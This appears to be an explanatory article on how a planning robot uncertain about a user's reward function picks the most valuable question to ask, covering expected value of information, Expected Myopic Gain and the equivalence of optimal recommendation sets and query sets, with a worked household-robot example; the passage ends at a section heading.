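# Choosing the most informative question to ask when a robot is uncertain about a user's reward function

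## Planning for a user whose reward function is uncertain

A robot that acts for a person needs to know what the person wants, but instructions usually leave part of that out. Someone who tells a household robot to clean may never have said what it should do about a leaking pipe. Planning researchers represent what a person wants with a *reward function*, which gives each action in each situation a number that is higher for what the person likes better. A robot that is unsure of the reward function can act on a guess or ask the person a question. Questions differ greatly in how much their answers improve the robot's plan, and researchers who study query selection try to find the question that improves it most.

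The idea of valuing a question by how much it improves the resulting decision goes back to Ronald Howard's 1966 information value theory. *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation* (Chajewska, Koller and Parr, 2000) used it to choose questions about a patient's preferences among prenatal tests. *Selecting Operator Queries using Expected Myopic Gain* (Cohn, Maxim and colleagues, 2010) applied it to robots that plan many steps ahead. *Optimal Bayesian Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Choice Query Sets* (Viappiani and Boutilier, 2010) showed that the best set of products to ask a shopper about is also the best set to recommend. *Characterizing EVOI-Sufficient k-Response Query Sets in Decision Problems* (Cohn, Singh and Durfee, 2014) proved that a robot with a single question and k possible answers loses nothing by asking which of k decisions the user prefers. *Approximately-Optimal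 Queries for Planning in Reward-Uncertain Markov Decision Processes* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2017) applied these results to a planning robot and added a way to build a good question without listing every plan.

### Policies, rewards and beliefs

This work models planning as a Markov decision process (MDP). *Optimization Frameworks & Learning Algorithms for Discrete-Time Mean Field Games* (Guo and Laurière, 2026) gives the standard definition of an MDP, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a starting point, transition probabilities, a reward function and a time horizon. For a household robot, a state might record where the robot is, which rooms are clean and how wet the floor is. The transition probability P(s′ | s, a) is the chance that taking action a in state s leads to state s′. "Markov" means that this chance depends only on the present state and action. The reward r(s,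 a) is what the robot receives for taking action a in state s.

A policy π says which action to take in each state. It covers more than a list of steps would, because it also has an instruction for the states that bad luck may lead to. The value of a policy under a reward r is the total reward that the robot expects to collect if it starts in state s₀ and follows π to the last step, n:

V(π, r) = E[ r(s₀, a₀) + r(s₁, a₁) + … + r(sₙ, aₙ) ]

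Here E is the average over all random outcomes. With finitely many states, actions and steps, some deterministic policy achieves the highest possible value, though its choices may have to depend on the time left as well as the state. For tasks without a fixed end, researchers usually discount future rewards by a factor γ below 1 for each step, so that the total stays finite.

Zhang and colleagues replace the reward function with a finite list of reward candidates and a belief ψ, which gives each candidate a probability. One candidate is the user's true reward function, which the user knows but the robot does not. Everything else in their model is certain, so the robot knows exactly how its actions work and the user answers every question correctly.

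An answer changes the belief by Bayes' rule. If the user gives answer j, the new probability of candidate r is

ψ(r | j) = Pr(j | r) ψ(r) / Σ Pr(j | r′) ψ(r′)

where the sum runs over all the candidates r′. The term Pr(j | r) is the response model, the robot's assumption about how the answer depends on the true reward. For a user who never errs it is 1 or 0, so an answer strikes out the candidates that contradict it, and the survivors keep their relative odds. The rule cannot raise a probability from zero. If what the user really wants is missing from the list, no answer will add it.

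Chajewska and colleagues proposed estimating the starting belief about a user's preferences from the databases of patients' preferences that medical centres already collect. Where there are no such data, Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), suggest choosing a distribution that fits the task. It could be uniform if nothing is known about the rewards, or it could make most states nearly worthless and a few very valuable if the task is to reach a goal.

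### A household robot with time for one plan

Suppose that a household robot has time to carry out one plan before its user comes home. Four reward candidates are equally likely. Under r1 the user cares about the kitchen, under r2 about the study, under r3 about the hall, and under r4 about a leak. The robot can choose among six plans, each of them a policy, with these values:

| Plan | r1 (kitchen) | r2 (study) | r3 (hall) | r4 (leak) | Average |
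|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: clean the kitchen | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| B: clean the study | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| C: clean the hall | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| M: tidy all three rooms | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 2.25 |
| D: repair the leak | 0 | 0 | 0 | 12 | 3 |
| E: mop the leak and tidy a little | 2 | 2 | 2 | 7 | 3.25 |

If the robot cannot ask, its best choice is E, with an expected value of (2 + 2 + 2 + 7)/4 = 3.25. Yet E is not the best plan under any of the four candidates. A user who cares about the kitchen would rather have A, and a user with a leak would much rather have D. A robot that planned for only one candidate would never choose E, which has the highest expected value only because it does tolerably well under every candidate.

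A robot that knew the true reward would pick whichever of A, B, C or D matched it, for an expected value of (4 + 4 + 4 + 12)/4 = 6. This is 2.75 more than the best plan achieves without that knowledge, so no question can raise the expected value by more than 2.75.

Partial knowledge may change the plan. Suppose the robot learns that the leak does not matter to the user. Bayes' rule removes r4 and leaves the other three candidates at one third each. M is now worth 3, E is worth 2 and a plan for a single room is worth 4/3, so the robot switches from E to M. It still has no idea which room the user cares about, but finding out would gain it only one point, the difference between 3 and 4. *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems*, which treats the user's preferences as a hidden state to explore, makes the general point that an optimal decision usually requires much less than full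 knowledge of what someone wants.

These averages make sense only if all the candidates measure reward on the same scale. Dividing every value under r4 by three makes a repaired leak worth 4, the same as a clean room, and lowers E to about 2.08, below M at 2.25. The belief therefore has to cover how strongly the user cares as well as what the user cares about. Chajewska and colleagues set the scale by giving the worst outcome a utility of 0 and the best a utility of 1, then placing the other outcomes according to the gambles a person would accept.

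### One question, and why the robot should be the one to ask

The user's time and attention limit how many questions the robot can ask, so it usually can't remove all doubt. The prenatal-testing problem that Chajewska and colleagues studied had more than 70 outcomes, even after they left out the impossible and very rare ones. The usual way to measure how someone feels about a single outcome is to ask a series of questions, such as whether the person would take a pill that cures a condition with probability p and otherwise kills painlessly, with p changing until the answer flips. People need training to answer such questions, many contradict themselves anyway, and few would sit through hours of them.

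Zhang and colleagues study the extreme case, in which the robot may ask only one question, with a fixed number k of possible answers. Most homes wouldn't need so strict a limit, since a user who can answer once can probably answer twice. The single-question case still matters because planning a whole sequence of questions is so hard that researchers commonly choose each one as if it were the last. Answers can also be slow to arrive. Cohn, Durfee and Singh, in *Planning Delayed-Response Queries and Transient Policies under Reward Uncertainty*, study a robot that must decide how to behave while it waits for an answer.

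The limit on the number of answers matters as much as the limit on questions. If the number of answers were unlimited, the robot could ask which plan is best, and Cohn, Singh and Durfee observe that no question is worth more than that one. In the household example, the user would choose among six plans. But an MDP with only 20 states and 4 actions has 4²⁰ deterministic policies, about a trillion, which is far too many for anyone to choose from.

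Instead of asking questions, the robot could watch an expert perform the task and infer a reward function that would explain the behaviour. Abbeel and Ng studied this approach, called learning from demonstration, in 2004. The inference itself is called inverse reinforcement learning. The approach suits tasks such as driving, where the reward is hard to write down and good examples are plentiful. In Ramachandran and Amir's Bayesian version, the probability that the expert takes an action rises exponentially with the action's long-run value under the true reward. The robot can then use a demonstration to update its belief over reward functions, just as it would use an answer.

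With demonstrations, however, the user decides what to show without seeing what the robot is unsure about. Zhang and colleagues have the robot start the exchange for this reason. For example, someone who tidies the kitchen on a dry day gives the robot no evidence about leaks. Even relevant demonstrations can be ambiguous. Ramachandran and Amir describe a four-state MDP in which at least three quite different reward functions explain the same behaviour. By asking a question, the robot can directly address the uncertainty that affects its plan. The two methods also combine well, since the robot can use a belief learned from demonstrations as the ψ from which it chooses its question.

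### Finding the best plan by averaging the rewards

Six averages were enough to find E. A robot with a trillion policies cannot work through them one by one, but it has a shortcut, which is to average the rewards before it plans. Define the mean reward as

r̄(s, a) = Σ ψ(r) r(s, a)

with the sum over the reward candidates. The policy that is best for r̄ is also the best policy under the belief. Ramachandran and Amir proved this for discounted rewards, and the reason is that the value of a fixed policy is linear in the reward.

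The easiest way to see the linearity is through the *occupancy measure* of a policy, written x(s, a): the expected number of times that a robot following the policy will be in state s and take action a. Suppose that one pass of a mop dries a patch of floor with probability 0.8, and that the robot keeps mopping until the patch is dry. The expected number of passes x satisfies x = 1 + 0.2x, since there is always a first pass and each pass has a 0.2 chance of leading to another. So x = 1.25. If the user's reward function charges one point per pass, mopping costs 1.25 points on average. The same bookkeeping works for any policy and any reward:

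V(π, r) = Σ x(s, a) r(s, a)

with the sum over all pairs of state and action. The counts x depend on the policy and on the transition probabilities, and the reward has no effect on them. Averaging V(π, r) over the belief therefore averages only the factor r(s, a), and the result is V(π, r̄). As this holds for every policy, the policy with the highest average value over the candidates must be the one with the highest value under r̄. It also has the smallest expected shortfall from what the robot could have achieved with full knowledge, because that benchmark does not depend on the policy the robot picks.

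The result holds if the robot knows the transition probabilities and learns nothing more about the reward while it acts. Cohn, Maxim and colleagues point out that when the transition probabilities are uncertain too, planning with their averages is exact if the robot can never return to a state it has left, but in general is only an approximation. If the robot could learn about the reward by watching the user's face halfway through the cleaning, a policy that reacted to what it saw might beat the best policy for r̄.

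What remains is an ordinary MDP with a known reward, and one way to solve it is a linear program, a problem of maximising a weighted sum subject to linear constraints. Its unknowns are the occupancy counts themselves:

maximise Σ x(s, a) r̄(s, a)

subject to Σ x(s′, a′) = δ(s′, s₀) + Σ x(s, a) P(s′ | s, a) for every state s′, and x(s, a) ≥ 0

The sum on the left of the constraint runs over the actions a′, and the sum on the right runs over all pairs (s, a). The term δ(s′, s₀) is 1 for the starting state and 0 for every other state. The constraint applies the mop equation to each state, so the number of times the robot acts in a state equals the number of times it enters that state, counting the start as an entry. In this form, which Zhang and colleagues use, the task has to end or the counts could grow without limit. Syed, Bowling and Schapire (2008), in *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear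 Programming*, multiply the right-hand sum by γ to cover tasks that never end.

Syed and colleagues also prove that every set of counts satisfying their constraints belongs to some policy, so the program covers exactly the counts that policies can produce. To recover the policy, the robot takes action a in state s with probability x(s, a) / Σ x(s, a′). In a state that the policy never reaches, this fraction is zero divided by zero, and Guo and Laurière note that the robot can take any action there. *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that the possible occupancy measures form a convex polytope, a solid with flat faces and corners. A linear objective always reaches its maximum at one of the corners. For the MDP with 20 states and 4 actions, the program solves for 80 unknowns instead of comparing a trillion policies.

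Value iteration, which works backwards from the last step, is one of several other methods that find the same policy. The advantage of the linear program is that it represents a policy as a list of numbers, on which one can place further constraints. Syed and colleagues added constraints to learn from demonstrations, and their program ran up to a hundred times faster than the earlier iterative method. Zhang and colleagues use constraints to build questions.

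In the household example, one planning run with the mean reward finds E and its value of 3.25. Four more runs, one for each candidate, give values of 4, 4, 4 and 12, which average to the ceiling of 6. The expected value after asking a question lies between 3.25 and 6, and calculating it takes another planning run for each answer the user might give. Cohn (2016), in *Maximizing Expected Value of Information in Decision Problems*, identifies these repeated runs as the main source of computation in choosing a good question.

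## Scoring a question by how much better the plan should become

Suppose the household robot is considering asking "Shall I repair the leak or tidy the rooms?", which offers the user a choice between plans D and M. Before asking, the robot can work out what it would do after each answer. A user who cares about any one of the rooms would choose M, and a user who cares about the leak would choose D. The robot therefore assigns probability 0.75 to "tidy" and 0.25 to "repair". After "tidy" it would carry out M, which would then be worth 3, and after "repair" it would carry out D, which would then be worth 12. The average is 0.75 × 3 + 0.25 × 12 = 5.25, which is 2 points more than the 3.25 the robot expects from plan E if it does not ask.

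The figure of 5.25 is the question's *expected posterior utility* (EPU), and the improvement of 2 is its *expected value of information* (EVOI). Viappiani and Boutilier (2020), in *On the equivalence of optimal recommendation sets and myopically optimal query sets*, define both for any question with a known response model. For a planning robot, the definitions become

EPU(q, ψ) = Σ Pr(j) max V(π, r̄ⱼ)

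EVOI(q, ψ) = EPU(q, ψ) − max V(π, r̄)

The sum runs over the answers j to question q, and each maximum is over all policies π. The term r̄ⱼ is the mean reward under the belief the robot would hold after answer j.

To calculate a question's EPU, the robot first finds the probability of each possible answer, Pr(j) = Σ Pr(j | r) ψ(r), by summing over the reward candidates. For each answer, it then updates the belief by Bayes' rule, averages the rewards under the new belief and solves the resulting MDP. The EPU is the sum of the new plans' values, each weighted by the probability of its answer. The value of the best plan without asking is the same for every question, so the question with the highest EPU also has the highest EVOI. Zhang and colleagues describe scoring every possible question this way as "straightforward but expensive".

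The robot could instead ask "Is it the kitchen?" Here is the calculation for both questions:

| Question | Answer | Probability | Best plan afterwards | Value of that plan | Value of E | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repair the leak or tidy the rooms? | Tidy | 0.75 | M | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| | Repair | 0.25 | D | 12 | 7 | 5 |
| Is it the kitchen? | Yes | 0.25 | A | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| | No | 0.75 | D | 4 | 3.67 | 0.33 |

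The kitchen question has an EPU of 4 but an EVOI of only 0.75. Both questions separate one candidate from the other three, so they remove the same amount of uncertainty. But after a "no" about the kitchen, the robot still doesn't know whether there is a leak to deal with, which matters most to its plan. Full knowledge of the reward would add 2.75, the most any question could add, and the choice between D and M provides almost three quarters of that.

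### When bad news is worth having

If the user answers "tidy", the robot's expected value falls from 3.25 to 3, because the robot now knows that it will not earn 12 points by repairing a leak. Subtracting the old value from the new one would give this answer a score of −0.25, even though the answer helps the robot. Without it, the robot would have carried out E, which is worth only 2 to a user who cares about the rooms.

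Cohn, Maxim and colleagues therefore compare the new policy with the old one under the updated belief:

Gain(q, j) = max V(π, r̄ⱼ) − V(π₀, r̄ⱼ)

Here π₀ is the policy the robot would have followed without asking. The gain can't be negative, because the robot can still choose π₀ after hearing the answer. For "tidy" the gain is 3 − 2 = 1, and for "repair" it is 12 − 7 = 5.

The average gain over the answers equals the EVOI. Plan E is worth 2 after "tidy" and 7 after "repair", which average to its value before the question, 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 7 = 3.25. Subtracting 3.25 from the new plan's value after each answer would therefore give the same average of 2, but the scores would be −0.25 and 8.75 instead of 1 and 5. Because these scores are more spread out, a robot that estimates the average from a random sample of answers would need about five times as many samples for the same accuracy.

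The idea of gain came from research on robots that learn by trial and error. In *Model based Bayesian Exploration* (1999), Dearden, Friedman and Andre considered what an agent would gain by learning the true value of one action. If the action turns out to be better than the current favourite, the agent switches to it and gains the difference in value. If the action is the current favourite and turns out to be worse than the runner-up, the agent switches to the runner-up. Otherwise the agent's choice doesn't change, and the gain is zero.

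A robot can thus be very unsure about something that isn't worth asking about. If every plan begins with the robot crossing the same doormat, the user's dislike of this lowers the value of every plan equally and cannot affect the choice between them. In *Active Reinforcement Learning*, Krueger, Evans and colleagues (2020) built a test environment around such unavoidable states. The environment is a corridor that forks at the end, so only the rewards in the last two states are worth learning.

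### Why asking cannot lower the expected value

No question has a negative EVOI if the robot's model is correct. Cohn, Singh and Durfee give a short proof, which starts from the fact just seen with plan E: for a fixed policy, the average value over the possible answers is the value before asking. So

max V(π, r̄) = max Σ Pr(j) V(π, r̄ⱼ) ≤ Σ Pr(j) max V(π, r̄ⱼ) = EPU(q, ψ)

The robot must use the same policy whatever the answer on the left side of the inequality, but it may choose a different policy for each answer on the right. It could still choose the same one every time, so the extra freedom cannot make it do worse.

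This is a case of *Jensen's inequality*, which states that the average of a convex function's values is at least its value at the average. A function is convex if its graph never rises above the straight line between any two of its points. The function here is the value of the best plan as the belief changes. Let p be the probability of the leak, and divide the rest equally among the three rooms. Plan M is then worth 3 − 3p, plan E is worth 2 + 5p and plan D is worth 12p. The robot takes the plan with the highest value, which is M up to p = 1/8, E from there to p = 2/7, and D above that. The value of the best plan is therefore the upper edge of three straight lines, which is convex because it can only bend upwards.

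The user's choice between D and M moves p to one end of this graph, to p = 0, where the best plan is worth 3, or to p = 1, where it is worth 12. The EPU lies on the straight line between these two points, at 3 + 9p, and the EVOI is the vertical gap between that line and the upper edge. The gap is 2 at p = 0.25. It is widest at p = 2/7, where E and D have the same expected value, and it shrinks to zero at both ends, where the answer is already certain.

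The result holds on average, so asking may not help every user even if the model is correct. For example, after a "no" to the kitchen question, the robot repairs the leak. If the user cares about the study or the hall, the repair is worth 0, while E would have been worth 2. Such users make up half of the cases and would have been better off if the robot had not asked. The EVOI is still positive because the robot gains 2 points if the user cares about the kitchen and 5 if the user cares about the leak.

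The proof also depends on using one belief both to predict the answers and to value the plans. If that belief or the response model is wrong, asking a question can make the plan worse even on average. For example, a user with a leak might misunderstand the question and answer "tidy". A robot that assumes its user never makes mistakes would then carry out M and ignore the leak, whereas under E it would at least have mopped up the water.

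### Deciding whether to ask at all

If asking had no cost, a robot with a correct model would have no reason not to ask. But a question takes up the user's time, so the robot has to weigh this cost against the EVOI. Cohn, Maxim and colleagues have the robot find the question with the largest EVOI after subtracting its cost, and ask it only if the result is positive. *Active Collaborative Filtering*, which is about systems that recommend products based on other people's ratings, applies the same test and counts delay, bandwidth and mental effort among the costs.

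The penalty for asking a question has to be in the same units as the reward. If the household robot loses half a point for asking, the choice between D and M has a net value of 1.5 points and the kitchen question has a net value of 0.25. If the penalty is one point, asking the kitchen question is worse than asking nothing. If the penalty is above 2.75 points, the robot doesn't need to look for a question, since even full knowledge would be worth less than the penalty.

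Longer questions may take the user more effort to answer. Suppose we subtract half a point for each option the user has to read and consider. Asking the user to choose among A, B, C and D would reveal the true reward and has an EVOI of 2.75, but subtracting 2 points for the four options leaves 0.75. Asking the user to choose between D and M has an EVOI of 2, and subtracting 1 point leaves 1, so it is the better question.

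The rule also determines how sure the robot must be before it acts without asking. If asking deducts half a point, the robot should ask whether to choose D or M whenever the probability of a leak is between about 4% and 83%. The range is lopsided because the user loses 12 points if the robot tidies the rooms when it should have repaired the leak, but only 3 for the opposite mistake. So a 5% chance of a leak is enough to justify the question, while a robot that is 85% sure of a leak should repair it without asking.

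Krueger and colleagues study a harder version of this decision, in which an agent sees the reward for its latest action only if it accepts a fee. Because the reward varies at random, one observation seldom changes which action looks best. The EVOI of a single observation may therefore be close to zero even when a series of observations would be worth the fees. An agent that values each observation as if it were the last can stop observing too early.

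### Expected Myopic Gain

Cohn, Maxim and colleagues call their method *Expected Myopic Gain* (EMG). It is myopic because it ignores anything the robot might learn later, although the gain includes all the reward the robot will collect after the answer. The researchers prove that EMG chooses the best question when the robot can ask exactly one question in its present state and never changes the policy it settles on after hearing the answer. This is because a robot that will learn nothing more can do no better than follow the best policy for its belief, and EMG compares questions by the value of that policy after each answer.

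They tested the method in 2010 on two toy problems. In the tree problem, the robot makes two moves and ends in one of four final states, each with a reward of 0, 1 or 2. In the grid problem, it crosses a map of nine states to reach a goal, and each move has a 10% chance of taking it in the opposite direction. The reward in a grid state can be −10, −2, 0 or 1. A state's reward may vary at random, and the robot starts with a uniform belief over the probabilities of the possible values. It can ask about one state, and a simulated user replies with that state's true reward probabilities.

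The researchers drew 10,000 complete problems at random from the robot's starting belief. In each one they let the robot ask its question and replan, then measured how much more the new policy would earn than the old one. They ran the experiment ten times and averaged the results. For comparison, they scored a question chosen at random and two choices that require hindsight. "Best-fixed" is the single question with the highest average over the whole sample, and "omniscient" is the best question for each problem separately.

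| Problem | Random | EMG | Best-fixed | Omniscient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree | 0.0530 | 0.0576 | 0.0586 | 0.127 |
| Grid | 0.851 | 1.23 | 1.34 | 4.04 |

On the grid, the EMG question gained 45% more than a random one and came within about 8% of best-fixed. Cohn, Maxim and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to ties, since several questions were equally good in expectation and best-fixed was whichever happened to do best in that sample. The omniscient score was much higher, but this doesn't count against EMG, because a robot could match it only by knowing before it asked which state had, for example, a heavy penalty.

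On the grid, EMG sensibly selected questions about one of two states near the start, because the robot has to pass through at least one of them and can choose which. In the tree, however, a random question did almost as well as EMG, so careful selection would hardly have justified the computing time.

These results are good evidence that the calculation works when its assumptions hold, but much weaker evidence about real users, because the problems came from the robot's own belief and the simulated user always answered correctly.

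The researchers then dropped the condition that the robot learns nothing after its question, and gave it the answers to one or two further random questions it had not expected. EMG's choice was still almost as good as best-fixed on the grid, at 1.82 against 1.84 with one extra answer and 2.27 against 2.28 with two. However, EMG now overestimated the question's value. This was clearest in a version of the tree in which the robot knew the rewards and asked about transition probabilities. EMG predicted a gain of 0.0212, close to the measured 0.0202 when no other information arrived, but the question added only 0.0164 with one extra answer and 0.0121 with two. If asking reduced the robot's reward by 0.015, it would have asked the question in the two-answer case and lost more than it gained.

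A question can also be more useful if the robot waits to ask it. In another experiment, the robot could move before asking its one question, and it waited as long as every possible answer would lead to the same next action. On the grid, waiting raised the gain from a question about transition probabilities from 0.715 to 0.869, because the robot could first see which danger it had strayed towards. The gain from a question about rewards stayed at 1.23, because knowing the rewards was already useful for choosing a route at the start.

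### Why the score is expensive and how estimates go wrong

The household robot's six plans can form 15 pairs. Finding the best pair by brute force would take 30 planning runs, one for each answer to each pair, which a computer can do easily. But the number of possible questions grows quickly in larger problems. In *Comparing Action-Query Strategies in Semi-Autonomous Agents*, Cohn, Durfee and Singh let a robot ask which of four actions the user would take in any of 441 states. Scoring all of these questions means solving 1,764 planning problems before the robot asks anything. An MDP with a trillion policies has about 5 × 10²³ pairs. Viappiani and Boutilier observe that maximising EVOI, even for a single question, is often too slow for a system that has to respond to a user, and that developers commonly use rules of thumb with no guarantee of quality.

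With a finite list of reward candidates, the robot can compute the probabilities and averages exactly, as sums. With a continuous belief, which spreads probability over infinitely many reward functions, it usually has to estimate them by sampling. Cohn, Maxim and colleagues used 500 samples for questions about rewards. The robot may also have to approximate the belief update, because after a user chooses among options, the updated belief usually has no simple formula, even if the starting belief had one.

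An exact EVOI is never negative, so a negative estimate must come from sampling error or a bug in the program. Suppose the household robot knows the right plan for each answer to the kitchen question but estimates the question's value by simulating ten users drawn from its belief. For each user, it subtracts the value of E from the value of the plan it would adopt after the answer, then averages the differences. The true average is 0.75, but the estimate will be negative about 22% of the time. With a hundred simulated users, it will be negative less than 1% of the time.

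Another warning sign is a ranking that changes when the program starts from a different random seed. If the robot tests the kitchen question on ten simulated users and the choice between D and M on ten others, it will rank the kitchen question higher about 12% of the time, even though that question's true value is 0.75 and the other's is 2. Testing both questions on the same ten users cuts this to about 1%, because a lucky or unlucky draw then affects both scores. A changing order is harmless if the questions are equally good, as "Is it the kitchen?" and "Is it the study?" are here. Repeated runs also show how large the errors are. Cohn, Maxim and colleagues ran their estimate for the tree 100 times and got a mean of 0.0212 with a standard deviation of 0.0018, about 8% of the mean. A single run could not reliably separate two questions whose values differed by less than that.

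An estimate can also be too high without any visible sign. Suppose the robot tosses a coin instead of asking the user whether to repair the leak, which tells it nothing about the user. It draws twenty simulated users and tosses the coin for each. By chance, the heads group may contain more users with leaks than the tails group. If the robot replans for each group, it may choose D for heads and M for tails. The coin toss will then seem to have a positive EVOI when the robot scores these plans on the same twenty users. The robot can correct for this by choosing its plans on one set of samples and scoring them on another.

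## Why offering a choice between policies loses nothing

A robot can only rank the questions on its list of candidates, and researchers have often chosen the type of question on that list for convenience. Some robots ask "What is the best action in this state?", which people find easy to answer. Others ask whether an unknown number exceeds a threshold, such as "Is the reward for reaching this goal above 0.5?", because the answer translates easily into a change in the robot's belief. Either list could leave out the most valuable question. The robot can't check every possible question, because there are infinitely many, even among those with only two possible answers.

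Cohn, Singh and Durfee proved in 2014 that when a robot is choosing from a finite set of decisions, whatever its belief, some question of the form "Which of these k decisions is best?" has the highest EVOI of all possible questions with k answers. The robot therefore needs to search only questions of this form. The household robot's decisions are its six plans, so it can find its best two-answer question by comparing 15 pairs of plans.

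### Turning any question into a choice between policies

The proof is a recipe for replacing any question with a choice between policies that is at least as valuable:

1. Take any question with k answers.
2. For each answer, find the best policy under the belief that the robot would then hold.
3. Ask the user to choose among those k policies instead.

Suppose the household robot considers asking "Is it the kitchen or the study?" A "yes" leaves r1 and r2, for which the best plan is M, worth 3. A "no" leaves r3 and r4, for which the best plan is D, worth 6 on average. Each answer has a probability of 0.5, so the question's EPU is 4.5. The recipe replaces this question with the choice between M and D, which has an EPU of 5.25.

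Only the user who cares about the hall gains. They would have to answer "no" to the original question, and the robot would then repair the leak, which is worth nothing to them. If the robot offers the two plans directly, they pick M and get 3 points. Everyone else ends up with the same plan as before.

The general argument works in the same way. Let πⱼ* be the best policy after answer j to the original question q. By Bayes' rule, we can add up the question's EPU candidate by candidate instead of answer by answer:

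EPU(q, ψ) = Σⱼ Pr(j) V(πⱼ*, r̄ⱼ) = Σᵣ ψ(r) Σⱼ Pr(j | r) V(πⱼ*, r)

For a user with reward r, the inner sum is a weighted average of the values of the k policies, because the probabilities of the k answers add up to 1. An average cannot exceed the largest of the numbers in it, so

EPU(q, ψ) ≤ Σᵣ ψ(r) maxⱼ V(πⱼ*, r)

The right-hand side is the value the robot would expect if each user picked their favourite among the k policies and the robot carried it out. After hearing the choice, the robot could switch to a better policy if there is one. The EPU of the new question is therefore at least as high as the right-hand side, which is at least as high as the EPU of the original question.

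This argument holds whatever the original question is about and however reliably people would answer it. If two answers lead to the same policy, the new question has fewer than k options, and the robot can add any other policy without lowering the right-hand side. Cohn, Singh and Durfee's version of the proof also covers beliefs over infinitely many candidates by grouping those that rank the decisions in the same order. A finite set of decisions has only finitely many orders, so there are finitely many groups.

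Zhang and colleagues applied the theorem to MDPs with uncertain rewards. In an MDP, the robot decides which policy to follow, so it can limit its search to policy questions, which ask the user to choose among k policies. The MDP defines the policies, so nobody has to write a list of questions in advance.

The robot also doesn't need to ask about outcomes it cannot achieve. Suppose it considers asking whether the user would prefer a repaired leak or three spotless rooms, but no plan can get all three rooms spotless in time. The recipe turns this question into a choice between plans the robot can carry out, and the new question is at least as valuable. Viappiani and Boutilier point out that this matters in practice because behavioural scientists often criticise questions about hypothetical products.

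### The value of carrying out what the user picks

The right-hand side of the last inequality is useful in its own right. Viappiani and Boutilier call it the *expected utility of selection* (EUS), the value the robot expects if it simply carries out the option the user picks. For a set S of policies π₁ to πₖ, they define it as

EUS(S, ψ) = Σⱼ Pr(j) V(πⱼ, r̄ⱼ)

Here answer j means that the user picked πⱼ, and r̄ⱼ is the mean reward under the belief after that answer. The formula for EPU is the same but with max V(π, r̄ⱼ) in place of V(πⱼ, r̄ⱼ), because the robot may replan after the answer.

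If the user never makes a mistake, the EUS has a simpler form. Adding up candidate by candidate again gives

EUS(S, ψ) = Σᵣ ψ(r) Σⱼ Pr(j | r) V(πⱼ, r)

A user with reward r is certain to pick the option with the highest value under r. If several options tie, it makes no difference which of them the user picks, because they are all worth the same. The inner sum is therefore just the highest value in the set:

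EUS(S, ψ) = Σᵣ ψ(r) maxⱼ V(πⱼ, r)

To find the EUS of a pair of household plans, we take the higher of the two plans' values under each reward candidate and average the results. For M and D, the higher values are 3, 3, 3 and 12, which average to 5.25. For E and D, they are 2, 2, 2 and 12, which average to 4.5.

The best pair is M and D, even though E and D have the highest expected values individually, at 3.25 and 3. Half of E's appeal on its own is that it does something about the leak, which adds nothing once D is on offer. M ignores the leak but does more for the rooms than E does.

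Viappiani and Boutilier give a similar example with four laptops. Half of the customers care only about battery life and the other half only about processor speed. Two balanced laptops each have the highest expected utility, 0.55, but offering both has an EUS of only 0.6. Offering the laptop with the best battery and the one with the fastest processor has an EUS of 1, because every customer finds exactly what they want.

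EUS also takes less computation than EPU. Once the robot has calculated the value of each option under each candidate, it only has to look up the highest values, whereas EPU requires a new search for the best decision after every answer. *Recommendation Sets and Choice Queries* (Viappiani and Boutilier, 2011) reports that an exact search for the best set among 187 products took 1,815 seconds with EPU and 405 seconds with EUS. For 506 products, it puts the times at two weeks with EPU and two days with EUS.

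### The best set to recommend is also a best question

Viappiani and Boutilier proved in 2010 that the set with the highest EUS also has the highest EPU, so the robot can use EUS in place of EPU to choose its question. This isn't obvious, because a set has a high EUS if most users would be happy with one of its options, but a high EPU if the robot can learn from the user's choice what to do next, even if none of the options is any good. The proof combines two inequalities.

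First, a set's EUS never exceeds its EPU. After the user picks an option, the robot can always carry out that option, but it may also find a better one. If the household robot offers E and D and the user picks E, the robot learns that the user doesn't care about the leak. It can then switch from E to M, which is why this pair's EPU is 5.25 and its EUS is 4.5.

The second inequality comes from the recipe in the previous proof. Viappiani and Boutilier define an operator T that replaces each option in a set with the best policy given that the user chose that option:

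T(S) = {π₁*, …, πₖ*}

We have already seen that the EPU of a question S is at most the value of letting users pick among the policies in T(S), so EPU(S) ≤ EUS(T(S)). For the pair E and D, T replaces E with M and keeps D. The EUS of M and D is 5.25, which equals the EPU of E and D.

Now let S* be a set with the highest EUS among all sets of k policies. For any other set S of k policies,

EPU(S) ≤ EUS(T(S)) ≤ EUS(S*) ≤ EPU(S*)

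The first step follows from the second inequality, the middle step holds because S* has the highest EUS, and the last step follows from the first inequality. So no set of k policies makes a better question than S*. By Cohn, Singh and Durfee's theorem, no other question with k answers is better than S* either.

If we replace S with S*, the chain begins and ends with the same number, so every step must be an equality. The EUS of S* therefore equals its EPU, so the robot gains nothing by replanning after the answer and can carry out the policy the user picked.

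Here are four of the 15 pairs in the household example:

| Plans offered | EUS | EPU | Plans after applying T |
|---|---|---|---|
| M and D | 5.25 | 5.25 | M and D |
| E and D | 4.5 | 5.25 | M and D |
| M and E | 4 | 5.25 | M and D |
| A and E | 3.75 | 4 | A and D |

The first three pairs are equally good questions, because each separates the user with the leak from the others. Only the first is also the best set to recommend, so a best question isn't always a best recommendation. If the robot offered M and E, a user who chose E would see it carry out D, a plan it had never mentioned. If it offered M and D, the user would get the plan they chose.

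A set of poor options can be almost as good a question as the best set. In another of Viappiani and Boutilier's examples, a customer chooses between two of five products, and the system is uncertain how much weight the customer gives to each of two features. One pair has the lowest EUS of all ten pairs, at 0.507, but an EPU of 0.673. The best pair has an EUS and an EPU of 0.674. The customer would be unhappy with either product in the first pair, but their choice shows which feature matters more to them, and the system can then recommend a different product. By the theorem, such a pair can never have a higher EPU than the pair with the highest EUS.

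This means a shopping site can use the same shortlist to offer products the customer may want to buy and to learn the customer's tastes, so it can let the customer decide when to stop looking and buy. Viappiani and Boutilier conclude that there is no trade-off between exploration and exploitation, but their theorem covers only a shortlist chosen as if the next answer were the last.

### Improving a question by repeating the recipe

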